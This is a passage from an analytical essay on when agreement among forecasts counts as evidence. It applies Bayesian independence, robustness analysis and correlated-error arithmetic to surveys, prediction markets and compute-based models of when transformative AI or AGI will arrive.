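Agreement supports a claim when the sources would probably have disagreed if the claim were false. If two people measure a table separately and both get 152 cm, that is good evidence, because two careless measurements would rarely produce the same wrong number. If one of them copied the other's figure, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the one measurement. If they both used the same stretched tape, they could agree and both be wrong. Philosophers and statisticians have studied how much evidence agreement provides in cases like these and in the many intermediate ones.

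### Five reports about 2040

Suppose a reader initially gives TAI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040, or odds of 1 to 4, and then sees five reports that all conclude it will. Each report was twice as likely to reach that conclusion if TAI does arrive by 2040 as if it doesn't. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, one such report doubles the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

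If the five reports are independent, each one doubles the odds, so together they multiply the odds by 32, from 1:4 to 8:1, or 89%. If four of the reports are copies of the fifth, the reader has seen only one report and should stay at 33%. The five documents could look the same in both cases.

The multiplication requires conditional independence. Two reports are conditionally independent if, once we fix whether TAI arrives by 2040, the conclusion of one report tells us nothing more about the conclusion of the other. Writing T for arrival by 2040 and R₁ and R₂ for the two reports' conclusions, this means

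P(R₁ and R₂ | T) = P(R₁ | T) × P(R₂ | T),

and the same equation has to hold if TAI doesn't arrive by 2040. The reports don't have to be unrelated. Accurate thermometers in the same room rise and fall together because they all respond to the temperature, and good forecasts should agree for the same reason. The problem comes when their mistakes also go together.

Even a small chance of a shared error makes agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose each report has an 80% chance of concluding "by 2040" if that is true and a 40% chance if it is false, which keeps the two-to-one ratio. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that all five reports contain the same error, which leads them to "by 2040" whatever the truth. If each report's overall chances stay at 80% and 40%, five agreeing reports raise the probability to only 46%. If "by 2040" is false, five independent reports would all conclude it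 only about 1% of the time, so a shared error is by far the most likely explanation for a wrong consensus.

### Robust results and illusory ones

Scientists often check a result by trying to reach it in several ways, which philosophers call robustness analysis. The best-known argument for doing this with models is in Levins (1966), *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Every model in biology contains simplifications, so it is hard to tell whether a result comes from the model's central idea or from one of its simplifications. Levins recommended building several models that share the central idea but simplify in different ways, and he summarized the approach as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

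His example was the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. One of his models had two distinct environments, and another had a continuous range. Both ignored genetics, so he added a third model with a single gene in two variants, and all three supported the claim.

Levins also described a result that only looked robust. In the standard equation for population growth, species that reproduce faster have smaller average populations. The same result holds in a quite different model with many predator and prey species. But both models use the same number, r, for both how fast a population grows when it has room and how fast it crashes when it doesn't. Biologists had never meant r to describe crashes. If predators also remove a fixed proportion p of the population, the standard equation gives a stable population of K(1 − p/r), where K is the number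 the environment can support. This population rises with r, so species that reproduce faster now have larger populations. The philosopher William Wimsatt called agreement of this kind illusory robustness.

Schupbach (2018) reports in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that Wimsatt also gave a simple argument for real robustness. If each of n methods has a probability p of misleading us, and they fail independently, the chance that they all mislead us is pⁿ. As in the example of the five reports, five methods that are each wrong 40% of the time would all be wrong together about 1% of the time. The argument is valid, but it assumes independence, which is usually the hardest part to establish.

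Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement between models proves very little. If we know at least one model in a set is true, and all of them imply a result, the result must be true. But if we know every model is false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement doesn't show that the result is true. Orzack and Sober also pointed out that models with a common central assumption can't be independent.

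In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins replied that Orzack and Sober had misunderstood the method's purpose. Call the shared assumption C and the simplifications V₁, V₂ and so on. If C implies the result when combined with each V, and the Vs cover all the reasonable possibilities, then C implies the result without help from any particular simplification. Scientists still have to use observation to find out whether C is true.

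Levins's reply limits what agreement can show about AI timelines. Suppose many models are built on the assumption that TAI arrives once developers can afford enough computation, and all give dates around 2050 despite using different estimates of the brain's computation, developers' budgets and chip prices. Their agreement would be good evidence that the assumption leads to dates around 2050, but not that the assumption is true, so someone who rejected it would have no reason to change their mind.

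### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach argues that philosophers have put too much emphasis on independence. His main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. Brown first suspected that the cause was peculiar to that plant species, so he tried other kinds of pollen and saw the same motion. The cause might still have been some vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved too. Later experimenters varied the container, the liquid and the lighting. The physicist Jean Perrin eventually concluded that the motion must come from within the liquid.

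These experiments were far from independent. They used much of the same equipment in much the same way, so a flaw in one would probably have affected the others. They weren't conditionally independent either, because if the motion came from a vital force in pollen, seeing it in one kind would make it more likely in the next. The experiments were still convincing because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open.

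On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support for a claim when we would expect it to repeat the earlier result if the claim is true, but to give a different result if a rival explanation is true. The more plausible the rival was, the larger the gain. Suppose that after some early agreement a claim has a probability of 40%, a rival explanation also has 40%, and other possibilities have 20%. A new method then gives the result that the claim and the other possibilities predicted but the rival ruled out. The claim rises to 40/60, or 67%. If the rival had started at 5%, with the claim still at 40%, the claim would have risen only to 42%. If the new method would have given the same result under every explanation, the claim stays at 40%, however different the method looks from the earlier ones.

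By this standard, another survey of machine-learning researchers would do little to rule out a bias they share. The experiments with the wording of the AI Impacts survey were more useful, because they could have shown that the wording made no difference, but they showed that it mattered a lot. Similarly, biologists found that the mesosome, a bag-shaped structure in early electron-microscope images of bacteria, depended on how they had prepared the samples, and they concluded that it wasn't a real part of the cell. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) point out in *Robustness analysis* that it can be valuable to find that a result isn't robust.

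Philosophers disagree about whether any of this works as well for models as for experiments. *The epistemic value of independent lies* argues that defences of model agreement based on probabilistic independence fail in most if not all cases, and Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of Schupbach's alternative. One difference is that Brown had to observe his minerals to find out whether they would move, whereas the result of replacing one simplification in a model with another depends only on the mathematics. Such a replacement can show which assumptions a forecast date depends on, but not that they are true.

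### Whether varied evidence is always better

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann argued that two reports from the same source can sometimes be stronger evidence than two from different sources. As a simplified example, suppose each source has a 10% chance of being reliable. A reliable source is always right, while an unreliable one answers at random and says "yes" one time in five. If one source says "yes" twice, the evidence favours "yes" by 3.8 to 1. If two separate sources each say "yes" once, it favours "yes" by only 2.4 to 1. A random source would rarely say "yes" twice in a row, so the repetition suggests that the source is reliable.

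Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that their model treats unreliable sources as random, when many are biased and tend to make the same mistake every time. If the unreliable source in the example always repeats its first answer, two "yes" answers from it favour "yes" by only 1.6 to 1, and the two separate sources are again stronger evidence.

AI forecasts seem closer to Claveau's case. Any bias in the wording of the AI Impacts survey, for example, probably carries over from one round to the next. Similar dates in two rounds may show that opinions are stable, but they are weak evidence that those opinions are right.

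### Agreement among climate models

Climate scientists face this problem because they often cite agreement between models as a reason for confidence. Schupbach cites a rough survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles doing so since 1990. *When Climate Models Agree* (Parker 2011) examined whether such agreement could make a prediction likely to be true, justify much greater confidence in it, or make the evidence for it more secure against later discoveries of error. None of the arguments Parker examined established any of the three for the models of the time and interesting predictions about future climate, and she called her findings "disappointing".

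This doesn't mean the case for global warming is weak, because it rests on more than agreement. Schupbach also discusses the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who looked at 14 climate models that all include rising greenhouse gases as a key cause of warming. She argues that their agreement supports the claim that these gases cause warming in the real world. Climate modellers can build on well-tested physics and check their models against past temperatures. Nobody can check a model of TAI against past arrivals of TAI, so agreement among TAI models probably deserves less weight than agreement among climate models.

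Dethier thinks Parker is generally right, but with an important class of exceptions. He thinks agreement is an unreliable sign when the hypotheses can be true together, as overlapping ranges can, and a better one when at most one of them can be true. Claims about AI timelines are often of the unreliable kind, since "AGI by 2050" and "AGI by 2060" can both be true. If five forecasts give dates between 2035 and 2040 and five others give dates between 2055 and 2059, all ten agree on "AGI by 2060". But the first five could be twenty years too early and still be right about 2060, while an error of five years could make the others wrong. Dethier suggests there are more informative ways to use climate models than asking whether they agree. For timelines, this means looking at the dates and their uncertainty instead of counting how many fall before a cutoff.

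### How many sources correlated forecasts are worth

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources, each giving an estimate with some error, carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is easy to calculate if all the sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation.

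Let each of n forecasts have an error of typical size σ, so that its variance is σ². Let r be the correlation between any two errors. If r is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1 they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors contains σ² once for each forecast and rσ² once for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

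The average of m independent forecasts has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Correlation of errors (r) | 5 sources count as | 20 sources count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the errors of five forecasts have a correlation of 0.6, the forecasts are worth about 1.5 independent ones. If each is typically wrong by 15 years, their average is typically wrong by 12.4 years, compared with 6.7 if they were independent. Adding more forecasts doesn't help much, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or about 1.7. The average of an unlimited number of forecasts would still typically be wrong by 11.6 years. Clemen and Winkler note that the value of each additional source can fall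 very quickly.

Weak correlations matter too when the group is large. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, their answers would provide as much evidence as those of just under ten independent people. Surveying thousands of researchers reduces the effect of individual errors, but not of an error the whole profession shares.

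By the same formula, if the five reports in the example are like measurements with normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.6, their agreement doubles the odds about 1.5 times. This raises the probability of TAI by 2040 from 20% to 41%, which is much closer to the 33% for five copies than to the 89% for five independent reports.

Real forecasts also differ in accuracy, which can make an extra source worth even less. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991) examines how much information another expert adds when their errors are correlated with those of the experts already consulted. Suppose one forecast is typically wrong by 10 years and another by 20. If their errors have a correlation of exactly 0.5, the less accurate forecast adds nothing to the more accurate one. Errors can also be negatively correlated, meaning that one source tends to be too early when the other is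 too late. Two equally accurate sources whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 are worth as much as four independent sources of the same accuracy.

Nobody can yet calculate r for AGI dates, because AGI hasn't arrived and the forecasts' errors are still unknown. The only direct measurements of r come from forecasts of nearer events, whose errors may be correlated to a different degree.

### Why forecasts depend on each other

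Forecasts can depend on each other because they use the same fact, they make the same assumption, or one forecaster copied another. The correlation could be 0.6 in all three cases, but the agreement would mean something different in each.

Two forecasters may both move their dates earlier because they have seen the same measurements of AI progress. If the measurements are sound, both forecasts have some support, but treating them as two independent pieces of evidence would count the measurements twice.

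Shared evidence can even make agreement worth more than it would be between independent forecasters. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies experts whose opinions depend on each other in this way and reports some surprising effects. To see how one could arise, suppose two forecasters start from the earlier odds of 1 to 4 on TAI by 2040. Both know a discouraging fact that halves the odds, such as a long history of failed attempts, and each has separate evidence that multiplies the odds by four. Each ends up at 1 to 2, or 33%. Someone who treated them as independent would double the odds twice and reach 50%, but that counts the discouraging fact twice. Counting it once, together with both pieces of separate evidence, gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

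Two models may both assume that spending on computing power will keep growing. If it doesn't, both could be wrong in the same direction. If the assumption has a 30% chance of being false, that chance is still 30% even when a hundred models that share it forecast the same date. Their agreement can still be useful in the way Levins described, because it shows that the date doesn't depend much on the models' other details.

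It can be hard to tell a shared fact from a shared assumption. For example, two forecasters may cite the same graph of AI agents completing longer and longer tasks in METR's tests. That increase is a fact, but both forecasters may also be assuming that the trend will continue and that longer tasks on those tests mean similar progress towards AGI.

If one forecaster repeats another's date, the second forecast adds no evidence beyond whatever supported the original. Copying can also hide evidence, since the copier may have had reasons to favor a different date and never reported them. Partial copying, where someone moves only part of the way towards a published date, is probably more common and harder to detect. Someone who carefully checks another person's work before accepting the result does add some evidence, provided that they would have rejected a bad result.

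### Agreement that is too close

Forecasts can agree so closely that the agreement is suspicious. If each forecast is typically wrong by 15 years and the errors are independent, the forecasts' standard deviation, a measure of how far they lie from their average, should also be about 15 years. Correlated errors reduce this spread, because an error that all the forecasts share shifts them equally and doesn't change the distances between them. If σ is the typical error and r is the correlation between errors, the expected variance among the forecasts is σ²(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation falls to about 9.5 years.

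Suppose five forecasters each report a standard error of 15 years, but their forecasts have a standard deviation of only three years. If their errors were independent and normally distributed with the reported standard error, a spread that small would occur about three times in a thousand. The forecasts are much more likely to depend on each other or to be more accurate than the forecasters believed.

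Correlation therefore makes forecasts look more reliable even though it makes their average less reliable. Someone who assumed the forecasts were independent would divide the 9.5-year spread by the square root of five and expect the average to be wrong by about 4.2 years, when the correct figure is 12.4 years.

Too much agreement can also weaken the case for a claim when the reports are simple yes-or-no answers. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of a common error, the probability of TAI by 2040 peaks at just under 50% after three agreeing reports and falls to 21% after twenty. Even if TAI does arrive by 2040, each independent report has a one-in-five chance of missing it, so twenty correct reports in a row would be very unlikely. A common error is a better explanation for the agreement, and reports that share that error are not evidence about when TAI will arrive.

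To use this test on real forecasts, we need to know how large their errors are. The five judgment-based medians in Epoch AI's 2023 review have a standard deviation of about ten years. A spread that small would occur about a quarter of the time if each median had an independent error of 15 years, and about one time in forty if the errors were 30 years. The forecasters' own distributions don't show which error size is right, because the gap between their 10% and 50% dates ranged from 14 to 36 years. They were also forecasting different events, which could have made their dates closer together or further apart.

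Close agreement between forecasts doesn't show why they agree. Two actuaries estimating when a healthy 40-year-old will die may give ages within a year of each other, even though each knows the estimate could easily be wrong by 15 years. They agree because they use the same mortality tables, as they should. AGI forecasters could likewise agree on a date because they have all made sensible use of the same limited evidence. The date would be a reasonable estimate, but their agreement wouldn't make it any more precise.

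Finally, the test can miss a shared bias. If every forecaster made an independent estimate and then subtracted ten years out of excitement about AI, the distances between their dates would stay the same, so the dates could differ by as much as independent forecasts should and still all be ten years too early.

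## The case that the agreement is corroboration

Several people who have reviewed the forecasts treat their agreement, mainly on direction, as evidence about AI. Surveys, forecasting platforms and models use different methods and draw on different people, yet their dates have moved earlier. A mistake in one method shouldn't affect the others, so the simplest explanation is that AGI is closer than forecasters used to think.

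Sarma and colleagues make this argument most directly. After comparing expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power, they write of the move towards earlier dates that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal". They also rate the robustness of six kinds of evidence, giving "High" to the shift, to growth in computing power and to capital investment, but "Low" to specific dates. On this view, someone can be fairly confident that AGI is closer than it seemed in 2020 and still have little idea whether it will arrive in 2032 or 2045.

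Some forecasters moved to later dates in 2025, but those who see the agreement as corroboration reply that this shift was small compared with the move toward earlier dates over the previous five years. Kokotajlo's date went from about 2027 to about 2030, which is still two decades earlier than the medians of 2050 or later that were common in 2020.

The "High" rating can't itself support the argument. According to a note under the ratings, they measure the "consistency and independence" of each kind of evidence, not how well it predicts dates. Anyone who rates the shift "High" has already decided that the methods are independent. As evidence of the shift, Sarma and colleagues cite the AI Impacts survey, Metaculus and the review by 80,000 Hours. But that review summarises other people's forecasts, including the first two sources, so those appear twice.

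Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the RAND text. The human researchers report that they corrected drafts that sometimes overstated how confident a source was, and that they saw no sign of the errors leaning in one direction. Still, a model trained on what people have written about timelines will probably repeat the usual view of them, including the view that the methods are independent.

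### Methods that can fail separately

The best reason to take the common shift seriously is that the methods rely on different assumptions. The biological anchors method goes wrong if the brain is a poor guide to how much computation AI needs, but that error wouldn't affect a survey respondent whose forecast doesn't depend on the brain. The respondent might misjudge how fast the field is moving, but this wouldn't change anyone's estimate of the brain's computation.

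Sarma and colleagues report something else that helps the case. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. If working together doesn't make people agree, then shared surroundings may not be enough to explain why whole methods moved the same way. (People who disagree about the date can still react alike to news, so this helps only a little.)

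But the same researchers warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can give them correlated errors. They want more varied models, partly to find out whether the apparent convergence reflects "genuine signal or shared blind spots". They also suggest that readers understand the assumptions behind the forecasts instead of averaging the forecasts as independent data points. This advice is hard to reconcile with the claim that the methods are independent.

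The evidence that the models' estimates changed is also mixed. Sarma and colleagues cite Cotra's change from about 2050 to about 2040, but the 2040 date was her personal forecast and used a lower bar for TAI. A better example they cite is a calculation that put newer data into models of computing power and produced a date around 2030. They don't count outside-view priors among their three methods, although they describe these priors as a check on errors that more detailed models may share. Their analysis also largely assumes that investment and improvement will continue roughly on their current path, as do many of the forecasts.

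### Karnofsky's synthesis

In 2021, before much of the recent shift, Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* used several methods together to support one forecast: a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, first round | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Biological anchors | Over 10% | 50% by 2055 | 80% |
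| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's conclusion | Over 10% | 50% | 67% |

Only the survey and biological anchors support Karnofsky's 50% date. The priors give a probability close to his for 2036, but only about a quarter of his for 2060. He used them, along with work on economic history, to argue that TAI this century wouldn't be so surprising that it needs extraordinary evidence. He didn't use them as a third estimate of the date. This is a more careful argument than saying that many methods agree, because a method can remove a reason for doubt without giving the same date.

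It still leaves two matching estimates, and Karnofsky himself had doubts about the one from the survey of AI researchers. He saw signs that the researchers weren't thinking hard about the question, and he compared relying on them alone to asking solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. If the respondents gave the question little thought, their agreement with the biological anchors estimate is weaker corroboration.

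He also disclosed that many of the reports he used came from Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to run. He and his colleagues had suspected for years that AI might make this the most important century in history, and they produced the reports partly to check that idea for a fatal flaw. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls in the first post on her Substack that an 8,500-word post from 2016 had already argued for a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. The later reports could have overturned that figure and didn't, which is some evidence for it, but they weren't independent estimates.

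How strongly the agreement corroborates the forecast depends on who checked the reports for flaws. Machine-learning researchers reviewed biological anchors, economists reviewed a report on explosive growth, and academics who study probability reviewed the priors. Some disagreed on important points, but Karnofsky found no report that contradicted a clear expert consensus. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside critique, judged his probabilities reasonable given the reports and found that credible experts had reviewed all but two of them. These reviews make a simple blunder less likely. But an economist who finds no mistake in a growth model hasn't endorsed a date for TAI, and Karnofsky agreed with critics that the whole discussion was too "small, homogeneous and insular". He may be right that people should act on the forecast anyway, because waiting for a mature field of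 experts could take too long, but that argument doesn't corroborate the forecast.

### Experts with different weaknesses

80,000 Hours compares groups of people instead of methods. It found "different groups of experts with different weaknesses", none of which a non-expert could simply trust. If the groups do have different weaknesses, they might also make different mistakes.

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by | A weakness 80,000 Hours identifies |
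|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | Incentive to exaggerate |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | 2027 | Unusual interest in AI |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | About 2029 | Unusual interest in AI |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 | No expertise in forecasting |
| 33 superforecasters | 2022 | About 2048 | Less knowledge of AI |

According to the review, every group's forecasts had moved earlier in recent years, but it gives only one forecast for the superforecasters, from 2022, so it doesn't show that theirs moved. Such a shift would matter because a company leader's wish to raise money can't explain why a superforecaster with no stake in AI changed their mind. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel now have a median of 2047 if AGI arrives this century, which suggests that superforecasters have moved earlier too, although the definition is different and the people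 may be as well. Over the year to February 2026, however, Metaculus's 25% and 50% dates both moved two years later.

The three groups in the table with the strongest interest in AI (company leaders, Metaculus and Samotsvety) also gave the three earliest dates, which complicates the argument. These groups may know more about where AI is heading, or people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to join AI companies and answer questions about it on Metaculus. If selection explains much of the pattern, the three groups share a bias toward early dates.

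Groups with similar skills have also disagreed about the same event. Using Metaculus's definition, the 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2048. In October of the year of that forecast, Metaculus forecasters gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2039.

80,000 Hours concludes only that expert forecasts neither establish that AGI will come soon nor rule it out. If 30% of experts said that a plane was going to explode, it argues, a passenger shouldn't ignore them just because the other 70% disagreed. This argument requires that one group have a fair chance of being right, but not that the groups confirm one another.

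### Moving when the world moves

Those who see the agreement as corroboration can reply that good forecasts should move together. If AI improves faster than expected, good surveys, markets and models should all give earlier dates.

Forecasters using each method had real advances to respond to. 80,000 Hours takes the 13-year shift in the 2023 survey as a sign that ChatGPT and other language models had surprised researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets often shifted to earlier dates soon after major model releases, while forecasts based on computing power moved because algorithms had improved and training runs had grown faster than assumed in the original model. Those measurements add some evidence beyond impressions of a chatbot. But better algorithms and larger training runs also made the new systems impressive, so the two kinds of evidence partly reflect the same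 progress. Someone who already knows how much AI has improved since 2020 learns little more from the fact that forecasters noticed the improvement.

The forecasts also moved by very different amounts. Metaculus's median moved about 37 years, from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026, while the AI Impacts survey's date for HLMI moved only 14 years between the 2016 and 2023 rounds. Metaculus's date went from later than the survey's to much earlier. Each source kept roughly the same definition, so changes in definition can't easily explain the difference. At least one of the two must have been badly wrong before or be badly wrong now.

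Some descriptions of the shift are too neat. Sarma and colleagues say surveys have moved consistently towards earlier dates, but the figures they give first move later, from about mid-century in a survey by Müller and Bostrom to 2061 in the first AI Impacts round, and then earlier, to 2047. They also say the range of estimates has narrowed, which is true of their figures in years. The medians of biological anchors, the survey and Metaculus spanned 20 years around 2020, while Metaculus and the latest survey they had were 14 years apart by early 2026. But the range grew relative to the time left until the forecast dates, as the longest wait went from 1.7 times the shortest to three times.

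### Money behind the forecasts

Investors have more to lose than survey respondents do. Sarma and colleagues describe large technology companies' spending as an implicit forecast. When they wrote, more than $300 billion a year was going into AI infrastructure. Cyc, a knowledge base that was the largest project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade. Companies that spend 600 times as much in a single year presumably expect a large return.

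It is much less clear from companies' investments when they expect AGI. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres that will earn $1 trillion if AGI arrives within ten years and nothing if it doesn't. The company breaks even on average if the chance of AGI in that time is only 10%. Data centres also earn money from ordinary AI products, so the spending could make sense at an even lower probability. Large investments show that companies take AGI or some other profitable form of AI seriously, but they are compatible with a median forecast for AGI of 2030 or 2060.

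Sarma and colleagues add several reasons for caution. The biggest investors are often the companies making the boldest predictions, so the predictions justify the spending and the spending makes the predictions look credible, which the RAND researchers call circular. Companies may also invest mainly because they fear a competitor will get there first, and a few very rich ones may have nowhere better to put their money.

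Investment also helps cause the progress it supposedly predicts. Forecasts influence funding, and the money buys computing power that may make AGI arrive sooner. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. Chip makers adopted that rate as a target and worked to meet it. If AI works the same way, the spending is a good reason to expect faster progress. But models of computing power already include that spending as an input, so anyone who treats it as a separate forecast counts it twice.

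### The European assessment

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Sarma and colleagues present this conclusion as a further sign of convergence and call the report an independent assessment "reviewing the same evidence".

The assessment by Negele and colleagues can't be another independent forecast if it used the same evidence as the others. They reviewed about 300 sources. To estimate when AGI will arrive, they combined existing surveys, platform forecasts and models, then looked for limits on computing power, data or algorithms that would make AGI implausible in the near term. If the forecasts they combined were all ten years too early, their estimated window would probably be too early as well.

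The institutions overlap too. RAND Europe published the assessment, and RAND lists its own Center on AI, Security, and Technology among the organisations behind it. The lead author belongs to that centre, where Sarma and colleagues also worked. Contributors from the Centre for Future Generations, Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere made it more than an in-house review, and the search for limits could have led them to reject the early dates. So the assessment is a useful second reading of the evidence, but its window doesn't count as another forecast that agrees.

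Forecasts can spread widely through repetition. Negele and colleagues quote a 2025 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. Her statement shows that short timelines had reached the highest level of European politics, but it doesn't make those timelines more likely to be right unless the Commission had evidence of its own.

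### What the case needs

The shift toward earlier dates can count as corroboration only if at least one method could have stayed the same or moved later while the others moved earlier for a bad reason. For example, people may have overreacted to ChatGPT and its successors. That would have moved forecasts from surveys, Metaculus and company leaders earlier, so their agreement does little to rule out an overreaction. A model of computing power is more useful here, because excitement about a chatbot can affect it only through its builders' choices.

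The model is less useful as corroboration if progress has been fast only because spending grew at a rate that can't last. The spending would have moved the model's forecast earlier, and the systems it produced would have done the same to forecasts from surveys and platforms. So the case is stronger against overexcitement than against a shared mistake about what drives progress. Even the case against overexcitement depends heavily on models that few people have checked independently.

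Events that gave the methods reasons to move in different directions would help test whether they are independent. If spending on chips fell sharply while AI systems kept improving, a model based on computing power should give later dates, but researchers impressed by the new systems might not. If the dates then diverged, that would be good evidence that the methods respond to different things, and their earlier agreement would deserve more weight.

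## The shared assumption that computing power keeps growing

The methods may agree because most of them depend on computing power continuing to grow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Models based on the brain project that growth into the future. Benchmark scores have risen along with it, and survey respondents have seen the systems it made possible. If the growth stopped, nearly all the forecasts could turn out to be too early.

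The shared assumption is that compute will keep growing and that more compute will keep making AI more capable, all the way to TAI or AGI. To test how much a method depends on this assumption, one can find where compute growth enters its calculation, change the growth rate, and see how much the forecast changes.

### Where compute enters each method

In Cotra's biological anchors model, TAI becomes possible in the first year when

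spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ requirement.

The left side is the effective compute of the largest training run a developer would pay for. The requirement is the number of operations it would take to train TAI with 2020 algorithms. Each of Cotra's six estimates is very uncertain, so Epoch AI gives the full range as roughly 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations.

The faster effective compute grows, the closer together the dates from compute-based models fall, even when the modellers disagree enormously about what AGI requires. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that Cotra assumed that from 2025 spending and computation per dollar would each double about every 2.5 years, while better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years. Together these make 1.1 to 1.3 doublings of effective compute a year, or a tenfold increase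 every two and a half to three years. At that rate, two modellers whose estimates of the compute AGI requires differed by a factor of 1,000 would give dates eight or nine years apart. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute is now growing about tenfold every year, which would put the same two modellers' dates only three years apart.

The takeoff model in Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, multiplies the same three quantities, so their growth rates add:

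growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of computation per dollar + growth of spending.

Davidson mainly asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. He guessed that this requires 10,000 times more effective compute. In a simple calculation where effective compute grows tenfold every two years, that takes eight years. Modelling human investment and its bottlenecks more carefully lengthens this to about 12 years. Letting AI speed up research and economic growth as it improves shortens it to about five, and the median across many runs with uncertain inputs is three. The model's median date for AGI is 2043. Biological anchors gives 2053 with the same training requirements, so the ten-year difference comes from other assumptions, mainly Davidson's larger budgets and help from AI.

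Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses a benchmark based not on the brain but on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and performance. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median of 2036 from the model's default inputs, which extrapolate past trends. The three models differ in what they measure AI against and in how much AI speeds up its own development, but all depend on effective compute continuing to grow.

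Extrapolating time horizons looks different because compute doesn't appear in the formula:

years to target = doubling time in years × log₂(target horizon / current horizon).

Suppose that at the start of 2027 AI agents complete ten-hour tasks 80% of the time, and the target is tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours. That is 200 times longer, or 7.6 doublings. If the length of task they can complete at that rate doubles every seven months, agents reach the target in mid-2031, or in mid-2029 if it doubles every four months. Compute growth affects the answer only through the doubling time, which a forecaster can measure without asking what causes it.

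Davidson's semi-informative priors seem furthest from a bet on compute, because they start from AI's record of failure. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes the model as a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, generalises Laplace's rule by letting the forecaster choose f, the chance of success on the very first trial, and v, a number of "virtual successes" that controls how quickly failures change the estimate. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

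v / (v/f + n).

Laplace's rule is the case where v is 1 and f is 1/2. If v is 1 and f is 1/300, the chance of AGI is 1/364 in the year after 64 years without AGI, and about 4% over the 16 years to the end of 2036.

That 4% counts each calendar year as a trial. If a trial is instead a fixed percentage increase in the total number of researcher-years, the chance by 2036 is 8%. If it is a fixed percentage increase in the compute behind the largest AI systems, the chance is 15%. Davidson expected both inputs to grow quickly, so each year contains more trials. The 15% is also higher because half its weight goes to a version that starts counting when developers could first afford enough computation to run a human brain, so even this outside-view method relies partly on the biological one. Davidson's overall estimate of 8% uses equal initial weights for the three definitions and a 10% chance that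 AGI is impossible. In a comment in *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he explained that the top of his range depends on research inputs growing faster than their past average.

In Epoch AI's review, the models that depend most heavily on compute growth have medians between 2036 and 2053. The insights and phase-transitions models don't use compute, and both have medians after 2100. This is good evidence that the agreement among the compute-based models comes from their shared assumption that compute will keep growing, rather than from independent evidence.

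Surveys and forecasting platforms have no formula to inspect. A respondent can tell AI Impacts that HLMI will arrive by 2042 without knowing what a training run costs. But the AI systems that respondent has used are products of a decade of fast compute growth. A respondent who expects the next ten years to bring as much progress as the last ten is assuming that whatever drove that progress will continue. Forecasts from respondents who expect progress to come mainly from new ideas depend less on compute, but the published medians don't show how many respondents hold this view.

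### METR's trend as a common input

Several recent forecasts also rely on the same measurements. In April 2026, AI Futures Project called METR's time horizon "the best individual piece of evidence" for forecasting when AI will automate coding, while acknowledging that it has flaws. Partly because of new METR data, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, after seeing how capable Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was. With the ten-hour starting point used above, Kokotajlo's two changes bring the target about 20 months closer, roughly as far as his published median moved.

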